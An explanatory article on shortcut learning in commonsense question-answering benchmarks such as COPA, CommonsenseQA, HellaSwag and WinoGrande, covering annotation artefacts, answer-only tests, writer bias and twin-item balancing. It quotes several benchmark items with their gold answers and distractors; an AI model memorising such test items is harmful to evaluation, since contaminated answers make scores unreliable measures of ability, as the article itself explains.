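# Shortcut learning in commonsense question-answering benchmarks

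## What do commonsense question-answering benchmarks measure, and what is a shortcut?

Commonsense question-answering benchmarks are sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Researchers use them to test whether a model has knowledge that people rarely state, such as that a dropped hammer hurts or that someone who spills dinner will want to clean up. The model receives a question or an unfinished description, along with a short list of answers. Its score is the share of questions on which it picks the answer marked correct. A shortcut is a way of picking those answers that works on the benchmark's own questions without the everyday reasoning the benchmark is meant to test.

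Benchmark makers mostly define common sense by listing what falls under it. In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) list spatial relations, causes and effects, scientific facts and social conventions. For example, anyone told that a man called Simon hears a lawn mower will infer that it is close to him and probably outdoors. They also labelled 100 of their questions by the skills a person would use to answer them: 41% involved where things are found, 23% cause and effect, and 15% social convention, with some questions counted more than once. In *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) expect models that learn from text to have trouble because people seldom write down what everyone knows, a gap researchers call reporting bias. Few texts, for instance, warn against applying eyeshadow with a toothpick.

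### Six benchmarks

An item is a question together with its answer options. The gold answer is the option the dataset marks as correct, and the wrong options are distractors. Six benchmarks recur in the research on shortcuts, and their items look quite different.

- COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, covers cause and effect. Gordon, in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, gives the premise "The man broke his toe" and two possible causes: he got a hole in his sock, or he dropped a hammer on his foot. The gold answer is the hammer.
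- CommonsenseQA has short answers, often a single word. One item is "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, stream and bottom, and the gold answer is bridge.
- HellaSwag items are descriptions that need an ending. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, show one about a bearded man who talks to a camera and pulls faces. In the gold ending he picks up a razor and starts to shave. In the distractors he scrubs a floor, eats on a ladder, or wipes somebody's face before another man plays a flute.
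- PIQA pairs a practical goal with two solutions. To make an outdoor pillow, should one blow into a tin can or into a trash bag before tying it with a rubber band? The bag is the gold answer.
- Social IQA is about people's motives and reactions. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SocialIQA*, describe Alex, who has spilled freshly made food all over the floor. The options for what she will want to do next are to taste the food, to mop up (gold) and to run around in the mess.
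- WinoGrande items are sentences with a blank and two candidates to fill it. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, have one in which Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so that one of them had less time to get ready for school. The gold answer is Robert. With "more" in place of "less" it becomes Samuel. Two items that share their options but have opposite gold answers are twin items.

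| Benchmark | Year | Items | Options | Chance level | Reported human accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPA | 2011 | 1,000 | 2 | 50% | 99.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 2018 | 12,247 | 5 | 20% | 88.9% |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | about 70,000 | 4 | 25% | 95.6% |
| PIQA | 2019 | about 21,000 | 2 | 50% | 94.9% |
| Social IQA | 2019 | 37,588 | 3 | 33.3% | 84.4% |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | 43,972 (12,282 after filtering) | 2 | 50% | 94.0% |

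Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, or one divided by the number of options. Interpreting a score requires knowing the chance level, because 60% is ten points above it on PIQA and forty points above it on CommonsenseQA. The HellaSwag count is the one its creators announced. The training and development items counted in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?* (Kejriwal and Shen, 2020), plus a test set of about 10,000, total roughly 60,000.

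The human accuracy figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Talmor and colleagues based theirs for CommonsenseQA on the majority vote of five workers on each of 100 questions, and a sample that small has a margin of error of about six points either way. For Social IQA, Sap and colleagues measured 84.4% on 900 test items and 86.9% on 900 development items. COPA's near-perfect figure is partly due to how its items were selected. *SemEval 2012 Task 7* (2012) reports that two raters disagreed on 26 of the 1,000 items, and that these were replaced with items on which raters agreed.

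### Two ways of testing a model

The usual method in the early papers was fine-tuning. Researchers started with a language model, such as Google's BERT (2018) or its successor RoBERTa (2019), that had already learned general patterns from a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then trained it further on part of the benchmark and tested it on held-out items. Talmor and colleagues, for instance, put 80% of CommonsenseQA into a training set, 10% into a development set for choosing settings, and 10% into a test set.

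In the typical set-up the model processes each option separately, joined to the question, and produces one number for it. Call the numbers s₁ to sₖ for an item with k options. A standard formula turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ))

Training adjusts the model to minimize the average −log p of the gold answer over the training items. At test time, the model's answer is the option with the highest probability. The model can use any feature that raises the gold answer's probability, because this procedure doesn't reward one reason for preferring that answer over another.

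How a benchmark's data is split and released affects the accuracy that later papers report. COPA has no training set, so Sakaguchi and colleagues trained on 400 of its 500 development items. The makers of several benchmarks keep the test set's gold answers private, so outside researchers often report accuracy on the development set instead. Kejriwal and Shen do this for every benchmark they use, and *WinoWhat* (2025) does it for WinoGrande.

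Zero-shot testing evaluates a model without training it on the benchmark. One method compares the probabilities that a language model assigns to different strings of words. For WinoGrande, the tester puts each candidate into the blank and chooses the sentence with the higher probability. For CommonsenseQA, Talmor and colleagues attached each answer to the question. A language model of the time scored 25.3% this way, barely above the 20% chance level, and 26.1% after they reworded some questions as statements. The largest version of BERT, fine-tuned on the benchmark, reached 55.9%. This gap likely helps explain why most of the early evidence about shortcuts concerns fine-tuned models.

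In the other version, the model has to name an option. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) includes a COPA prompt that explains the task, gives three solved items, and ends where the number of the chosen alternative should come. The solved items make this few-shot rather than zero-shot testing, although the model itself stays unchanged. *WinoWhat* lists a few-shot score of 87.5% on WinoGrande for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. In an older paper, Zellers and colleagues use "zero-shot" differently, for testing a model fine-tuned on HellaSwag on categories of activity absent from its training items.

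### Why a held-out test set does not catch a shortcut

In the standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. The traditional example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but in fact relied on his questioners' facial expressions and failed when he could not see them (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

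Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate shortcut learning with a small neural network that sorts pictures into stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns to classify the shapes by position. It does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when the experimenters move the shapes to other corners.

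They place such rules in a nested scheme. Only some possible decision rules fit the training items. Only some of those also work on new items from the same source (the others have merely memorised the training items). Only some of the rules that work on new items keep working when the source changes. A shortcut works on new items from the same source but fails when the source changes, while the intended solution works in both cases.

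A held-out split tests for memorisation only. Suppose that in some two-option dataset the gold answer happens to be the longer option in 70% of items. If the makers divide the items at random, the pattern will hold in about 70% of the training items and about 70% of the test items. A model that always picks the longer option then scores 70% on questions it has never seen, twenty points above chance, with no knowledge of the world at all. More items from the same source would not lower that figure. They would only measure it more exactly. (PIQA is free of this particular pattern: Bisk and colleagues report an average of 21.3 words for right and wrong solutions alike.)

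Splitting the data by subject does not remove the problem either. Talmor and colleagues made a second split in which the training and test questions were about different concepts, and fine-tuned BERT scored 63.6% on it, compared with 55.9% on the first split. On HellaSwag, BERT scored about five points lower on unfamiliar categories of activity. In both cases the subject changed but the method of producing the items stayed the same, so the model could still use any pattern that came from the method.

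Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty in the definition: people have to decide which solution counts as the intended one. Nobody disagrees about the stars and moons, but common sense is harder. Sakaguchi and colleagues object to an older test sentence, "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", because "predators" goes with "lions" far more often than with "zebras", so a model can resolve "they" by association. But knowing that lions are predators is also common sense. Some of the disagreement about the evidence arises because researchers differ on which associations count as shortcuts and which count as common sense.

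### Four things that are easy to confuse

An artefact is a regularity that a dataset's construction leaves in its items and that predicts the gold answer without being part of the intended task. It is a property of the data, whether or not anyone trains a model on it. Sakaguchi and colleagues found one in their own collection before they filtered it. In many sentences, a flattering description referred to the person or thing that the sentence had already presented favourably. Likewise, if William climbs beginner walls and Jason climbs advanced ones, "he was very weak" must refer to William. A cue is a particular feature, such as a word, a tone or a length, that a model can use to predict the answer without doing the intended task.

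*Navigating Shortcuts* distinguishes a spurious correlation in the data from a shortcut, which exists once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. An artefact that a model ignores doesn't weaken that model's score as evidence. A shortcut can also arise without an artefact. The lions and their predators, for example, are associated in the world at large, not just in one writer's sentences.

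Contamination is the presence of test items, or of the text they came from, in a model's training data. It can help a model answer correctly even when an item contains no artefact, whereas a shortcut works on items that are new to the model. Contamination is a risk when test items or their sources are publicly available. COPA's development and test sets have been available for download together, and Gordon writes that the organisers rely on competitors to behave ethically. The gold endings in one part of HellaSwag come from WikiHow, a public website of how-to articles, so a model's web training data may include the right ending even if nobody copied the benchmark.

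A wrongly marked gold answer is an error in a single item. Bisk and colleagues examined models' errors on PIQA and found that some of the answers marked wrong were correct, though confirming this took a web search. Such errors lower scores. If 5% of the gold answers are wrong, a flawless reasoner scores 95%. They also make the highest scores harder to interpret, because a model that scores above 95% must be matching some of the wrong gold answers.

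### From a high score to common sense

When Zellers and colleagues released HellaSwag in May 2019, their best model scored 47.3%. They extrapolated that reaching human-level accuracy would take around a billion hours on a single GPU unless algorithms improved. By late August 2020, according to Kejriwal and Shen, the top entry on the leaderboard scored 93.9%, less than two points below the human score. On Social IQA, the top entry scored 83.2%, compared with 84.4% for people. Either models had come close to human common sense in fifteen months, or much of the rise had another source.

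The question is one of construct validity, which means whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), following the linguist David Schlangen, sets out what is needed to argue that it does. Speech transcription is useful in itself, so a system that does it well on representative recordings is a good transcription system. Predicting what Alex will do about the food on the floor has no practical use, so the task is interesting only as a sign of a wider capability. Its makers therefore have to show, with evidence beyond a leaderboard, that success depends on that capability, that the capability can be defined apart from the task, and that it carries over to other tasks.

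The earlier Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles written by experts, had already raised the same doubt. By 2019 models were scoring around 90% on variants of it. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) says that none of the systems with near-human scores could do commonsense reasoning, and says much the same of a system that later reached 91.2% on WinoGrande. This may well have been right, but it needs evidence from outside the benchmark, as would the claim that those systems could reason. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology as a default, proposing that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result equally well. They add that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities, so the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims such an ability but does not rule it out.

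Researchers have mainly used two tests to get that evidence. The answer-only test removes the question and leaves the options, so a model should score at chance level unless the options contain cues. When Sap and colleagues ran it on Social IQA, BERT scored 45.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 66.0% with the full item. The options alone therefore carry information about the gold answer, but this doesn't show that the model relies on that information when it also has the question. In the second test, cross-dataset transfer, researchers fine-tune a model on one benchmark and measure its accuracy on another. Kejriwal and Shen's RoBERTa system scored 76.9% on Social IQA after training on Social IQA and 51.0% after training on PIQA. A shortcut would produce a drop of that kind, but so, to some extent, would the difference between knowledge about people and knowledge about everyday objects.

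## How do unintended cues get into the questions?

Cues like the ones that let BERT beat chance on Social IQA when it saw only the answer options come mostly from decisions about who writes the questions and answers. Benchmark makers usually hire crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, to write thousands of questions and answers. Some use a language model to write the wrong answers. The decisions made for CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag in 2018 and 2019 still matter, because Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, count both among the widely used benchmarks for language models.

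### People write wrong answers in a different style

The story cloze task, a commonsense test from 2016, gives the first four sentences of a story and two possible fifth sentences. In one item, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he was trying to make her like him. In the right ending, she finds this charming and gives him a second chance, while in the wrong one, John is happy about being rejected.

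The Story Cloze Test was designed with care. The same worker wrote both endings for a story, so differences between writers couldn't reveal the answer. Both endings had to involve a character from the story and make sense when read alone. Nine baseline methods scored roughly 50%, the chance level, and no published result exceeded 60% for a year.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, then trained a classifier that was given only the ending, without the story. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The features were the ending's length, sequences of one to five words, and sequences of four characters. In the word sequences, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their parts of speech so that the classifier would learn style more than subject matter.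 They trained it on 3,366 endings and tested it on 3,742.

The classifier correctly labeled 64.5% of endings as right or wrong when it assessed each one separately. In the real task, each story has two endings and exactly one is right. When the classifier could compare the two, its accuracy rose to 72.4%, 2.3 points below the best system at the time. Schwartz and colleagues then added a language model's estimates of how well each ending fitted the story and reached 75.2%, a new record.

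The stylistic differences were small but consistent. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Right endings had more pronouns, adjectives and uses of "and", while wrong endings more often began with a name and used more negative words, such as "hates". Earlier research had found some of the same features in deceptive writing, and Schwartz and colleagues suggest that writing a wrong ending puts people in a different mental state. They did not test this, and some of the cues may simply come from easy ways to spoil an ending, such as negating it or swapping in the first common object that comes to mind. Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, found that "not" and "pizza" were both more common in wrong endings.

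The writing task can change people's style even when they are all writing sensible endings. The classifier could also distinguish the endings that people wrote for their own stories from the right endings that other people added to those stories, with 68.5% accuracy.

The evidence is mixed on whether better instructions would have prevented this. COPA's writers were told to be brief and to avoid names and slang, and the story cloze classifier scored only 53.2% there, close to chance, though COPA's smaller size may explain part of that. Sharma and colleagues gave writers stricter instructions for the story cloze task itself, asking them to keep both endings on the same subject, in a similar tone, and within two words of each other in length. An endings-only classifier that had scored 71.5% on the original items scored 70.9% on the new ones. They also had workers edit the last sentence of a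 finished story until the story stopped making sense, which lowered the score to 69.5%. On the final version of the dataset, after three people had checked every story, the classifier scored 64.4%.

Part of the reason may be that the new rules targeted the weaker cues. On the original items, length, sentiment and sentence complexity together gave an accuracy of only 50.3%, whereas word sequences alone gave 69.7%. It's much easier to tell a writer to match two lengths than to match the frequencies of thousands of short phrases.

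### Gold answers and distractors from different sources

Having a machine write the distractors avoids asking people to write falsehoods, but it means that people wrote the right options and a machine wrote the wrong ones. In *SWAG* (2018), Zellers, Bisk and colleagues started from pairs of consecutive video captions. The model being tested is given the first caption and the subject of the second, and has to choose how the second continues. For "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", the correct ending, taken from the real caption, is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. For the distractors, they had a small language model write 1,023 endings for each context. They then used adversarial filtering, which replaces distractors that simple classifiers can spot, and had workers reject gibberish.

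In SWAG's test items, the gold ending is a real caption and the distractors are machine-written, so any trace of machine writing marks an option as wrong. Some odd distractors remained. For example, in an item about a woman blow-drying a dog, one distractor has the dog trying to cut her face.

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, treat this as a confound, a second possible explanation for a high score. They noticed that the distractors still contained repeated words and other signs of machine writing after filtering. To see how much these could matter, they fine-tuned BERT on the four endings alone, without the context. It scored 70.0%, compared with 80.9% with the context. Chance is 25%, so BERT achieved about four fifths of its improvement over guessing without knowing what had happened in the video.

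The best endings-only model that Zellers and colleagues had tried scored about 43%. BERT was a stronger model tested on the same dataset. An artefact can therefore go unnoticed in a dataset until a model is strong enough to use it. Zellers and colleagues had warned of roughly this. Their filter used purely stylistic classifiers, and they thought subtle artefacts probably remained.

The 70.0% shouldn't all be attributed to style. Some endings are implausible in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose, and Zellers and colleagues deliberately didn't filter these out. A model that rejects such an ending is using knowledge about the world, even if it isn't reasoning about the video. Testing the model without the context can't show whether it used that knowledge or detected clumsy prose. Trichelair and colleagues take the other 10.9 points as a sign that BERT had some understanding of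 the situation described.

HellaSwag has the same mixture of sources. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) found language errors in 24.1% of its gold endings and 68.6% of its sets of three distractors. Newer language models write far better prose, but their distractors may still differ from human writing. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that when several models wrote distractors for the same questions, their distractors resembled each other and mostly differed from those written by people. The study compared which wrong answers the models came up with, not their style, so it only suggests that a classifier could tell the two sources apart.

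### A few people write most of the items

Recruiting a few good workers to write many questions each is cheaper than training hundreds. According to Talmor and colleagues, 122 people wrote questions for CommonsenseQA, but ten of them wrote more than 85%. If one of those ten has a writing habit that correlates with the right answer, a model can learn to use that habit as a cue.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for this in three datasets. Besides CommonsenseQA, they used OpenBookQA, which has multiple-choice questions based on scientific facts, and MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT in every experiment.

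The researchers first added the writer's identifier to each item. If knowing the writer helps a model choose the gold answer, accuracy should go up.

| Dataset | Without identifier | With identifier | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | 0.12 |
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | 0.018 |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | 0.0000005 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gain at least this large if the identifier were useless. The gain on CommonsenseQA is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Writers' habits may still matter there, because the model may already be able to work out who wrote an item without the identifier.

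Geva and colleagues next trained BERT to name the writer of each item, choosing among the five most prolific writers and "other". They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of a writer's items the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer, and has a maximum of 1. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five CommonsenseQA writers, and 0.8 for the most prolific OpenBookQA writer, who wrote 24% of the dataset. On MNLI, which has 380 writers and over 400,000 items, its scores stayed below 0.5.

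Recognising a writer is harmless unless it affects the answers, so they also tested models on writers whose work was missing from the training data. They held out either one prolific writer or five writers who had each written little. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with a random split of the same size, with standard deviations over repeated runs in brackets.

| Held-out writers | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
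| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the five most prolific | +4.2 (0.7), +7.7 (1.9), −2.8 (1.3), −3.8 (0.9), +1.6 (2.7) | −0.9 (2.7), −13.5 (1.7), −5.8 (0.7), +8.2 (5.2), +3.1 (1.1) |
| Five groups of minor writers | −9.5 (8.3), +6.5 (7.0), −6.1 (8.5), +1.6 (10.8), +1.8 (10.5) | −14.7 (6.2), −19.4 (8.5), −12.4 (5.5), −13.7 (8.5), −23.3 (7.8) |

Accuracy fell for all five groups of minor writers in OpenBookQA, by 12 to 23 points, which is hard to dismiss. There is no clear pattern for CommonsenseQA's minor writers. Each group wrote 44 to 100 questions, less than 1% of the dataset, and four of the five differences are smaller than their standard deviations.

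The single-writer results are also hard to interpret because some people write easier questions than others, so a model could do well on an unfamiliar writer simply because that writer's questions are easy. Geva and colleagues therefore moved 10%, 20% and then 30% of the held-out writer's items into the training set, removing other items to keep its size constant. Accuracy should rise quickly if the model had been unfamiliar with the writer's habits, but change little if the questions were just hard. It rose by 10 to 20 points for all five top writers in both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and barely changed on MNLI.

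This is the best evidence that writers' habits affect scores on CommonsenseQA. It includes writers whose questions had produced higher scores than a random split. Those questions were easy, which had hidden the effect. The model may have learned about the subjects that a writer's questions share instead of the writer's style, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. But BERT scored lower on CommonsenseQA's random split, where training and test questions share concepts, so shared subjects are less likely to explain the whole rise.

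### Writers save themselves effort

Crowdworkers have an obvious reason to work fast, and people often save effort by using rules of thumb, or heuristics. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) studied whether workers who rely on heuristics write questions that are easier to solve by shortcut. They had 73 people write 1,225 four-option questions about short Wikipedia passages, told them to make the questions challenging, and recorded their keystrokes and working time.

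From these records they computed signs of low effort for each writer. Some were simple, such as spending little time or typing few words. Others were signs that a writer was using particular heuristics. Someone who has just thought of a question has its answer in mind and may enter it as the first option, or may take the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage. A writer may also reuse phrasing or copy from the text. As a check, 49 of the writers took tests with puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is tempting but wrong. Their scores correlated moderately with several of the measures.

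Malaviya and colleagues then gave models only part of each item. A model scored 42% without the passage and 59% without the question, compared with 25% for guessing. These models did better on items by the writers who showed the strongest signs of heuristic use. The researchers also read the questions and found that those writers' items were less often valid and could more often be answered just by matching words with the passage.

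The effect on training was smaller. Malaviya and colleagues trained models on items from the third of writers who ranked highest on each measure, and compared them with models trained on items from randomly chosen writers. For five of the seven measures, the first group of models scored 3 to 3.5 points lower on other writers' items. For the other two, putting the right answer first and reusing words, there was no real difference. Malaviya and colleagues also say they replicated Geva and colleagues' finding that models generalise poorly to new writers, but their results offer little support for this. Splitting the data by random writers instead of by random items lowered accuracy by less than a point in five comparisons and raised it in the other two.

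All of this comes from a single reading-comprehension task, so it is only indirect evidence about commonsense benchmarks. The general mechanism seems likely to apply to them too, but the heuristics would be different. For example, CommonsenseQA has no passage to copy from.

The instructions that dataset makers give workers can also introduce patterns into the questions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the example questions shown to workers for 14 datasets. Four of PIQA's six examples contained "How do" or "How can", as did 43% of the items workers then wrote. In WinoGrande, 14 of the 19 examples joined their clauses with a word such as "because" or "but" followed by "the", as did 63% of the collected items. CosmosQA, a test of commonsense reading, had "What" followed by an auxiliary verb in seven of its eight examples and in 38% of its test items.

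People may naturally ask about practical tasks with "How do", but Parmar and colleagues found that the dominant pattern in two of the other datasets was much rarer when the data was collected without examples. The pattern seems to do limited harm in PIQA because both solutions answer the same question, so a model can't use its opening words to tell which one is right. A model trained on the full dataset had an F1 score of 20.7 on items with the pattern and 19.8 on the rest. The more likely problem is that the benchmark covers a narrower range of questions than its creators intended.

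### Building CommonsenseQA from ConceptNet

CommonsenseQA was designed with the story cloze results in mind, using a procedure meant to keep cues out of the answers. The procedure started from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts stored as triples, each made up of two concepts and the relation between them. For instance, the relation AtLocation links "river" and "waterfall".

1. Talmor and colleagues removed triples with vague relations, such as RelatedTo, along with concepts longer than four words and pairs of concepts with nearly the same spelling. This left 236,208 triples with 22 relations.
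2. They grouped triples in threes. Each group had one source concept, such as river, and three target concepts with the same relation to it, here waterfall, bridge and valley.
3. A worker wrote three questions for the group. Every question had to mention the source concept, and each target had to be the answer to exactly one of them. The instructions told workers to avoid words with a strong link to the answer, such as "open" when the answer is "door".
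4. The worker added two distractors to each question. One was another ConceptNet concept with the same relation to the source, and the worker made up the other.
5. Two other workers tried to answer each question, and it stayed in if at least one of them got it right. Of the 16,242 questions written, 12,247 made it into the dataset.

The river group produced these sister questions, the name used here for questions written from the same three targets:

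| Question, shortened | Waterfall | Bridge | Valley | Added distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where on a river can you catch water in an upright cup? | gold | distractor | distractor | pebble, mountain |
| Where can I watch the water fall and stay dry? | distractor | gold | distractor | stream, bottom |
| I'm crossing the river with wet feet and a dry body. Where am I? | distractor | distractor | gold | bank, island |

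Across the three items in a group, each target is the gold answer once and a distractor twice. Because the targets are the same in all three items, a rule that chooses among them without reading the question gives the same answer each time and is right exactly once. Its accuracy on a complete group is therefore always 33.3%. The story cloze task and SWAG have no such limit. The targets also come from the same database and are mostly one or two words long, which leaves little room for right and wrong answers to differ in style.

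The protection has gaps, because a rule that could always identify the two added distractors would still score 13 points above chance. One of these distractors is written by the worker and is always wrong, which is the SWAG problem on a small scale. Added distractors also differ between sister questions, and workers were encouraged to make theirs seem related to the question, so they may hint at what the question was. The dataset also omits a quarter of the written questions, so some groups are incomplete and have a target that appears only as a distractor.

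Using related distractors made the questions much harder. When Talmor and colleagues replaced them with random ConceptNet concepts, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 92.3%. They also seem to have avoided the simplest kind of overlap between question and answer, since *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) notes that the correct answer shares about as many words with the question as the distractors do.

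None of this controls how the questions are written. Workers composed them freely, and the same person wrote all three sister questions. A question's style can point to an answer only in combination with the options. Suppose one prolific writer tends to build questions around the most specific of the three places. A model that recognises the writer could then favour specific places, and the balanced targets would not prevent this. This example is hypothetical, because Geva and colleagues measured the effect of familiarity with a writer without identifying the habits behind it.

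OpenBookQA's workers wrote the distractors as well as the questions, and performance on unfamiliar writers dropped more, and more consistently, than it did on CommonsenseQA. That fits the idea that CommonsenseQA's design removed part of the problem, although OpenBookQA is also only half the size. Geva and colleagues recommend giving the training and test sets different writers. CommonsenseQA's main split instead assigns questions at random, and by their figures the five most prolific writers account for about 70% of the dataset, so most test questions come from people whose writing the model saw in training.

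## How can a model choose the right answer without reading the question?

A model can choose the right answer without reading the question if the right and wrong options differ in a way it can detect from the options alone. For example, a wrong option may be garbled, or right options may contain the word "a" slightly more often than wrong ones. Researchers usually look for such differences with an answer-only test, which removes the question and leaves the options. If accuracy stays high, the items did not require the question. In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019), Heinzerling compares this test to ablation, in which engineers remove part of a model to find out whether that part is useful.

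If a model that sees only the answer options scores well above chance on unseen items, something in the options predicts the answer marked correct. A score at chance is less informative, because it means only that this particular model learned no such pattern. A stronger model still might, as BERT did on SWAG. Both results describe the dataset, and researchers disagree about what they imply for a model that does see the question.

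The test became common through work on natural language inference, the task in MNLI. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple classifier only the second sentence of each pair. It labeled 67.0% of the items in one large dataset correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. Words like "nobody" were a clue to contradictions, probably because workers often wrote a contradiction by negating something. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six.

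Researchers still use the test on recent models. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) runs it with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and also checks whether the models have worked out the missing question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds that models that reason before answering still beat guessing.

### How much can one word give away?

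*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) investigates a suspiciously high BERT score on a task that gives a claim and a reason and asks which of two assumptions connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training. When BERT was given only the two assumptions, its best run still scored 71%.

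To find out what BERT could be using, they defined three measures for a token k, meaning a word or other small unit of text, in a dataset of n two-option items:

- Applicability, αₖ, is the number of items in which exactly one option contains k. If both options contain it, it can't help a model choose between them.
- Productivity, πₖ, is the number of those items in which the option containing k is the gold answer, divided by αₖ.
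- Coverage, ξₖ, is αₖ / n.

In the argument task, a model could use the word "not" as a cue in 64% of examples (the cue's coverage), and the cue pointed to the right answer in 61% of those (its productivity).

In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) applied these measures to COPA, the test of cause and effect. They counted words in its 500 development items, which served as their training data. The word "a" had the highest coverage, 21.2%, because it appeared in exactly one option in 106 of the 500 items. That option was the correct answer in 61 of those 106 items, so the word's productivity was 57.5%.

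Suppose a model uses this cue and nothing else. It picks the option with "a" in the 106 items where that is possible and guesses in the other 394. It can expect 61 + 394/2 = 258 correct answers, or 51.6%. In general, a rule based on one token has an expected accuracy of

½ + ξₖ × |πₖ − ½|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. If a word is more common in distractors, the rule can pick the option that lacks it. The table lists the five words with the highest coverage, along with the accuracy this formula gives.

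| Word | Applicability | Productivity | Coverage | Accuracy of the one-word rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 106 | 57.5% | 21.2% | 51.6% |
| the | 85 | 38.8% | 17.0% | 51.9% |
| to | 82 | 40.2% | 16.4% | 51.6% |
| was | 55 | 61.8% | 11.0% | 51.3% |
| in | 47 | 55.3% | 9.4% | 50.5% |

RoBERTa, trained and tested on the options alone, averaged 59.6% over three runs. A rule that used all five cue words in the table would reach only 56.9%, even if no item contained more than one of them. RoBERTa must therefore be combining many cues, probably including some longer than a word.

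The figure for "a" is weak evidence by itself. In 106 tosses of a fair coin, the split would be at least as uneven as 61 to 45 about one time in seven, so this imbalance could be luck. RoBERTa's 59.6% is much harder to explain by luck, because it came from 500 test items the model had not seen in training.

### Easy and hard items in COPA

Cues in the options don't matter much if models don't use them when given the full item. To test whether they do, Kavumba and colleagues split COPA's test set into 190 easy items, which the answer-only RoBERTa got right in all three runs, and 310 hard ones. They then fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on complete items and compared their accuracy on the two sets.

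BERT scored 83.9% on the easy COPA items, which a model could solve without the premise, and 71.9% on the hard ones. RoBERTa scored 91.6% and 85.3%. Both gaps are statistically significant. An older method, which was not trained on COPA, rated options by how strongly their words are associated with the premise in a large body of text. It scored 75.3% and 69.0%. BERT beat it by 8.6 points on the easy items but only 2.9 on the hard ones, so most of BERT's apparent progress came from the easy items.

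The evidence against RoBERTa is weaker. Its gap was 6.3 points, the same as that of the older method, which could not have learned which words are common in COPA's gold answers. Some of the easy items may therefore be easier for reasons other than cues. Kavumba and colleagues write in their summary that RoBERTa does not appear to rely on cues, but in their results they write that the gap suggests some reliance.

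The hard items also contain cues. At an average of 59.6%, the answer-only model got about 298 test items right per run, including the 190 easy ones. That leaves about 108 of the 310 hard items, or 35%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this shortfall comes from how the split works, because any item the model consistently got wrong was placed in the hard set. But it probably also means that the cues in many hard items favour the distractor, so a model that relies on cues would do worse on them than on items with no cues. Gururangan and colleagues, who had introduced this kind of split a year earlier, warned of a similar problem. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a sign that an item is not a contradiction.

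### Removing the cues with twin items

A better test is to make the cues useless and see what models can still do. Kavumba and colleagues had five fluent English speakers write a twin for each of the 500 development items, with a new premise that makes the original wrong answer correct. One original item says that a stain came out of a shirt and asks for the cause. The options are "I bleached the shirt", which is correct, and "I patched the shirt". In the twin, the shirt no longer has a hole, so "I patched the shirt" is correct.

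Every option in the resulting dataset, Balanced COPA, is the correct answer once and a wrong answer once. Any rule that uses only the options therefore scores exactly 50%.

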